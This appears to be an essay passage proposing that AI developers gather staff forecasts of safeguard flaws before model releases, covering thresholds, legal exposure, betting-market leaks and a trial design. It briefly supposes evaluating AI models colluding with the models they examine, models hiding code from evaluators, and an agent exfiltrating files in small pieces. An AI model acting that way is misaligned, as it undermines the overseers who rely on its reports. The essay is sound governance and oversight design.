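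2. The custodian writes ten to twenty questions with help from the evaluator and a few engineers. They cover at least five separate systems, so that one bug can't decide most of the answers. Each asks how likely it is that a flaw exists and how likely the evaluators are to report it if it does.
3. Two weeks before the start, the responsible managers record their official estimates, and the custodian locks them. Only then do staff receive the form.
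4. Staff have a week to answer and can change their forecasts until the evaluation begins. The comparison group of informed outsiders fills in the same form.
5. The custodian compares the official estimate with three groups of at least ten people each: those who built the safeguard, engineers who know it but aren't responsible for it, and everyone else.
6. The developer investigates the large gaps before it releases the model.
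7. When the evaluators have reported, the custodian scores everybody against the unredacted results and against the past rate of similar findings.

| Who | Before the evaluators report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | The scope statement, the questions and their own answers | Group forecasts, results and the developer's response to each alarm |
| Responsible managers | Group forecasts about serious dangers, once their own estimates are locked | All group forecasts and scores |
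| Senior safety executive and board safety committee | The same group forecasts, on the same day as the managers | The same, plus a list of void questions |
| Testers | The scope statement | The forecasts, for use in extra hours of testing |
| Custodian | All answers, under code numbers | The evaluator's ruling on each question |

The executive and the committee get the forecasts at the same time as the managers, so nobody can quietly drop an embarrassing result. Forecasts about minor weaknesses stay sealed until the evaluators report.

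The person who has to investigate a large gap should not be the one whose estimate caused it. One workable rule compares the official estimate with the median answer of the engineers who know the safeguard but aren't responsible for it, since similar people bet best at Google:

| How far the engineers' forecast is above the official estimate | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 29 points | The manager who gave the estimate | Explain the difference in writing within five working days |
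| 30 points or more | The senior safety executive | Have two engineers from another team attack the safeguard for three days, and decide on repairs before release |
| 30 points or more, on a question about a severe danger | The board safety committee | Read the results of those attacks and record its reasons before approving the release |

For rare disasters, a forecast of at least 10% that is five times the official estimate should count as a 30-point gap. Engineers who say 15% when managers say 3% would then trigger an investigation. Written comments have no threshold, and the custodian should immediately pass on even a single credible warning of severe danger.

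The company must investigate a large gap, but the gap doesn't automatically delay the release. An engineer who exaggerates a forecast to slow the release can therefore delay it by a few days at most.

False alarms limit how low the thresholds can be. Suppose there is no hidden problem, but each of fifteen unrelated questions still has a 5% chance of reaching the 30-point threshold. The chance that at least one does is 54%. Each evaluation would produce 0.75 false alarms on average, which would take up about four and a half days of engineers' work. The rule uses only one group because letting any of the three set off an alarm would create up to 45 chances of a false one.

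Each participant might need half an hour to answer fifteen two-part questions, far less than the typical participant spent in the Jisc pilot. The total would be 100 hours for 200 employees, or 20 hours for 40 engineers who know the systems well.

### Why might the company's lawyers object?

A company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes these forecasts down. Suppose the engineers' median forecast is a 45% chance that outsiders will find a flaw in a safeguard, the company releases the model anyway, and somebody gets hurt when the safeguard fails. The victim's lawyer would want to show the jury that forecast.

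The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices. A staff forecast that a safeguard would fail could well fall within such a demand. If the company had advertised the product as safe, the forecast might also help the FTC argue that the company had misled its customers.

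An outside custodian may not keep the forecasts from the FTC, since the agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations too. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies. An executive who had been told of a 35-point gap might have to explain under oath what happened next.

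An investigation also complicates the promise to delete individual answers on a set date. A company that expects an investigation or lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, so Anthropic and OpenAI might not be free to delete these answers now. It would be safer never to collect names. The survey system could give each employee a random code that nobody else records. The developer could then still track each respondent's accuracy over time, but couldn't reward individuals.

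Courts have been reluctant to protect voluntary safety reviews from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a ship's first mate sued his employer after he slipped, allegedly on leaked oil. The company withheld most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee, claiming a privilege for "self-critical analysis". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that no such privilege covers voluntary, routine safety reviews before an accident. It ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. A staff forecast made before a release looks much more like those minutes than like an investigation after an accident, which the court thought might deserve more protection.

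The judges reasoned that fear of disclosure would rarely stop companies from reviewing safety, because companies want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. The tax evidence described earlier gives some reason for doubt, since it suggests that a company might keep reviewing safety but record more reassuring estimates.

A federal district court in *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al* later wrote that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit recognises the privilege. The *Dowling* judges also cited a 1980 decision in which another appeals court refused to apply it because a government agency was seeking the documents, as the FTC is now.

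Developers could instead have lawyers run the exercise and claim attorney-client privilege. A similar claim succeeded in the Ninth Circuit's *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), which concerned a sheriff's board that reviewed deaths in custody and other serious incidents. The court protected the board's reports because their main purpose was to get legal advice about past and future liability. One of the three judges disagreed, noting that some reports didn't record a lawyer as present.

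That protection may reduce safety. California's state auditor had criticised the same board for seeming to care more about lawsuits than about prisoners' health. The board didn't review natural deaths, partly because they carried little legal risk, although they were about half of all deaths in custody. Only six of the 18 cases the auditor considered led to substantive changes in policy, procedures or training. An AI developer that designed its questions around liability could leave out dangers that nobody is likely to sue over. If it also scored the forecasts and shared them widely among engineers, a court might doubt that legal advice was their main purpose.

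Medicine has a better solution, a voluntary system set up by a 2005 federal law. Healthcare providers report safety problems to approved outside organisations, which analyse them. HHS, the American health department, can fine people who break the system's confidentiality. Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, litigants and government agencies generally cannot obtain this material by subpoena. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, lists exceptions, including criminal cases in which the material is important evidence of a crime and is unavailable elsewhere. In aviation, NASA removes identifying details from pilots' voluntary reports, and a federal rule stops the aviation regulator from using them to punish anyone, except after accidents or crimes.

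Neither arrangement covers forecasts at an AI developer. Congress could extend the medical model to forecasts held by an approved custodian while leaving test results and incident logs open to regulators. Without such a law, the company's lawyers have a reasonable objection, but it is easy to overstate because engineers already express similar worries in emails and chat messages, which a court can also demand. A forecast is most damaging if managers ignored it. If they tested the safeguard and fixed it, the file would also contain evidence that the company took care.

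### Could the forecasts leak into betting markets?

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the bets, so it isn't clear whether they concerned safety. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that betting platforms have courted people with inside information, saying that it makes prices more informative.

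Information that is widely available inside a company can still be valuable outside it. A Google engineer was accused of making about $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on the company's list of most-searched people. Google told ABC News that he had used a tool open to all employees (*Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). The market had put the winner's chance close to zero. In September the engineer asked a court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

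Evaluators can leak as well. One bettor or group used 19 linked Polymarket accounts to bet on whether 18 companies, all clients of the accounting firm KPMG, would beat earnings expectations. The accounts won 41 of 42 bets and earned about $22,000, but did much worse on companies with other auditors. American authorities were preparing to charge a KPMG employee, according to InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

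The questions sent to staff could help someone profit from betting on release dates. If a form mentions an unreleased model and the dates of its red-team test, an employee can guess roughly when the model will come out. The form should therefore use a code name and leave out the planned release date. The ban on outside betting should cover the custodian, the evaluators and the comparison group as well as staff. Few people should see the combined forecasts before the release, since these forecasts may be more informative than what any one employee knows.

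### What would simpler methods find?

Managers have other ways to learn what staff know. The costs below are rough estimates, and those for methods that involve the whole group assume 200 employees.

| Method | What it detects best | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecasts | Disagreement between staff and managers about a named danger | 100 hours of staff time, plus the custodian | Organisers must think of the danger first |
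| Anonymous survey | Pressure, distrust and, with an open question, unlisted flaws | 33 hours at ten minutes each | Hard to check against an outcome |
| Reporting channel | A problem that somebody has already seen | Little until a report arrives | No reports may mean safety or fear |
| Auditors' staff interviews | The reasons for a worry, and practice that differs from policy | $300,000–600,000 for a limited audit | Auditors speak to few people and know who they are |
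| Pre-mortem | Ways of failing that nobody had listed | 15 hours for ten people | Participants may be reluctant to speak in front of colleagues |
| More testing | Whether a particular weakness is real | 120 hours for one tester over three weeks | Testers may look in the wrong place |

More testing is the strongest alternative to staff forecasts. A skilled tester could attack the system for two and a half weeks in the total time that 200 employees would spend on their forecasts. A single METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security in three weeks. One tester's hours aren't a perfect substitute for many people's knowledge, but the comparison is a good reason to ask 40 well-chosen engineers instead of the whole company. It also suggests that the forecasts are best used to decide where testers should start.

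An anonymous survey could do that too. If it asked, "Which safeguard would you attack first, and how?", an engineer could describe a flaw that none of the organisers had thought of. But a manager can dismiss a vague complaint as the usual grumbling. It is harder to dismiss a forecast of 45% when the official estimate is 10%, especially if the same engineers were right last time.

In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the release has gone badly wrong, and each person explains why. Their explanations could supply better questions for a later forecast. If someone suggests that an agent might copy files in small pieces, the organiser can ask a wider group how likely that is. A pre-mortem alone lists possible failures without showing which ones people expect, and junior staff may avoid embarrassing explanations if their manager is in the room.

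Reporting channels and interviews are better when an employee already knows about a specific problem. The employee can say in a report where the flaw is, and California law gives some reports legal protection that a bare number probably lacks. An interviewer can ask how the employee knows. But neither method requires people who have only a hunch to say how strong it is. OpenAI's testers, for instance, felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off but might not have thought that worth a formal report.

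A developer with a release next month and no record of past forecasts would probably do better to run a ten-minute anonymous survey and test the most worrying answers. Forecasts become more useful after several evaluations, when managers can see whose warnings came true. Collecting forecasts alongside the survey would start that record with little extra work.

### Could AI models make the forecasts instead?

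*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes using AI models as inside forecasters for regulators. Unlike staff, a model doesn't fear a manager or own shares whose value depends on a release. A government agency or outside body would run several models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the chance of dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months. If the combined risk passed a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing further development until the forecast risk fell.

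Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a betting site. One example asks about an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people:

- The condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to general users before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
- The incident can happen anywhere in the world but must occur by June 2029.
- Access to GPT-7 must have been necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it.

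Stating the condition helps when a warning prompts a repair and then looks wrong, a problem that also affects staff forecasts. If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the condition isn't met, so the forecast doesn't count as a mistake, but the organisers can't score it either. The last requirement could also make the forecast hard to score, since experts might disagree for years about how much the model had contributed.

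The evaluating models might collude with the models they examine, so Abaluck proposes using models from different sources and hiding from developers which ones they are. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers without outside network access and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Developers that deliberately hid information would face fines, loss of permission to train or release models and, in some cases, criminal charges.

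These measures would be hard to carry out. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a regulator may struggle to find a strong evaluator from outside the companies it judges. A system with access to every leading developer's code would also be a very attractive target for spies. Abaluck accepts that some models may hide code from the evaluators.

Abaluck's analysis found that the best general-purpose models had become more accurate on public forecasting questions since 2024. They were about as accurate as the median member of the public who took part, but less accurate than proven superforecasters. The specialised AI forecasters described earlier do better. Neither result shows how well a model would forecast with a developer's private files, which might help it a great deal.

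Disasters that kill a million people are too rare for anyone to check whether forecasts of them are well calibrated. Abaluck would therefore test the models first on frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and small security incidents, and compare them with human forecasters. This is sensible but leaves a large gap, because a model that predicts release dates well may predict disasters poorly. Abaluck also doesn't specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, leaving that to later work and giving only the example that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action.

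A much smaller version looks promising as an early warning inside one company. The developer could run a model on its own computers, give it the documents that engineers use, and ask it the same fifteen questions. If it predicted the findings as well as the staff did, the company could update its forecasts daily and ask employees less often. If staff did better, they would probably be using information that nobody had written down. Employees might also write less down once they knew a model was reading their notes for signs of trouble. Abaluck suggests that developers could also involve staff by giving them money that they must use to trade on an internal prediction market.

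### A trial against a plain survey

A trial has to show whether forecasts are better than a cheap survey, and whether either is better than giving the testers nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already took part in METR's assessment in spring 2026. If each of the four arranged three external evaluations a year, a two-year trial would cover 24. Each evaluation would work as follows:

1. The custodian randomly divides the engineers who know the systems into two halves. One half forecasts fifteen findings. The other half spends the same half-hour describing, anonymously, the weaknesses that worry them most.
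2. The managers list the weaknesses they already know about and record their official estimates. The comparison group answers the fifteen questions, and so does an AI model with access to the company's documents.
3. Three teams of two engineers each attack the system for three days. One team sees the forecasts, another sees the survey answers, and the last sees neither. The custodian assigns people to teams by lot each time, so that differences in skill even out.
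4. A judge who doesn't know which team found what decides which flaws are real and serious. The developer repairs them immediately, but the outside evaluators attack the stored copy, so the repairs don't affect anyone's score.

The attacks would take 18 days of engineers' work per evaluation, or 108 days per company over two years, which a large developer can manage. The organisers should set at least three criteria for success before they send out the first form.

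**Accuracy.** A combined forecast that includes the staff should have a better Brier score than one that uses only the past rate of findings, the official estimate and the comparison group. The organisers should fix the weights in advance. The trial would produce 360 questions, but if they are as strongly correlated as the ten safeguards that shared a filter, they would provide only as much information as about 98 independent questions. Suppose one in five of the forecast findings occurs, and including the staff corrects forecasts that would otherwise be 20 percentage points off. The score would then improve by 0.04 on average, with a standard error of about 0.016, and the trial would detect the improvement about 70% of the time. It would detect a 10-point correction only about a quarter of the time, so failing to detect an improvement would not rule out a small benefit.

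The team that sees the forecasts should find a larger number of serious flaws than the team that sees the survey. If the teams tie in eight of the 24 evaluations, for example, the forecast team would have to find more in at least 12 of the other 16. That would happen only about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good.

At least one in three alarms (30-point gaps) should lead to a confirmed serious flaw that was not on the managers' list. Otherwise managers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

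If the survey team did as well as the forecast team, the developers could drop the probabilities and keep the survey. If the team that saw neither did just as well, the staff's time would be better spent on more testing. The AI model's score would show whether the developers needed to ask staff for probabilities.

The four companies should also agree that the custodian will publish the results and name any company that withdraws. Otherwise, the results might come only from companies willing to hear bad news.
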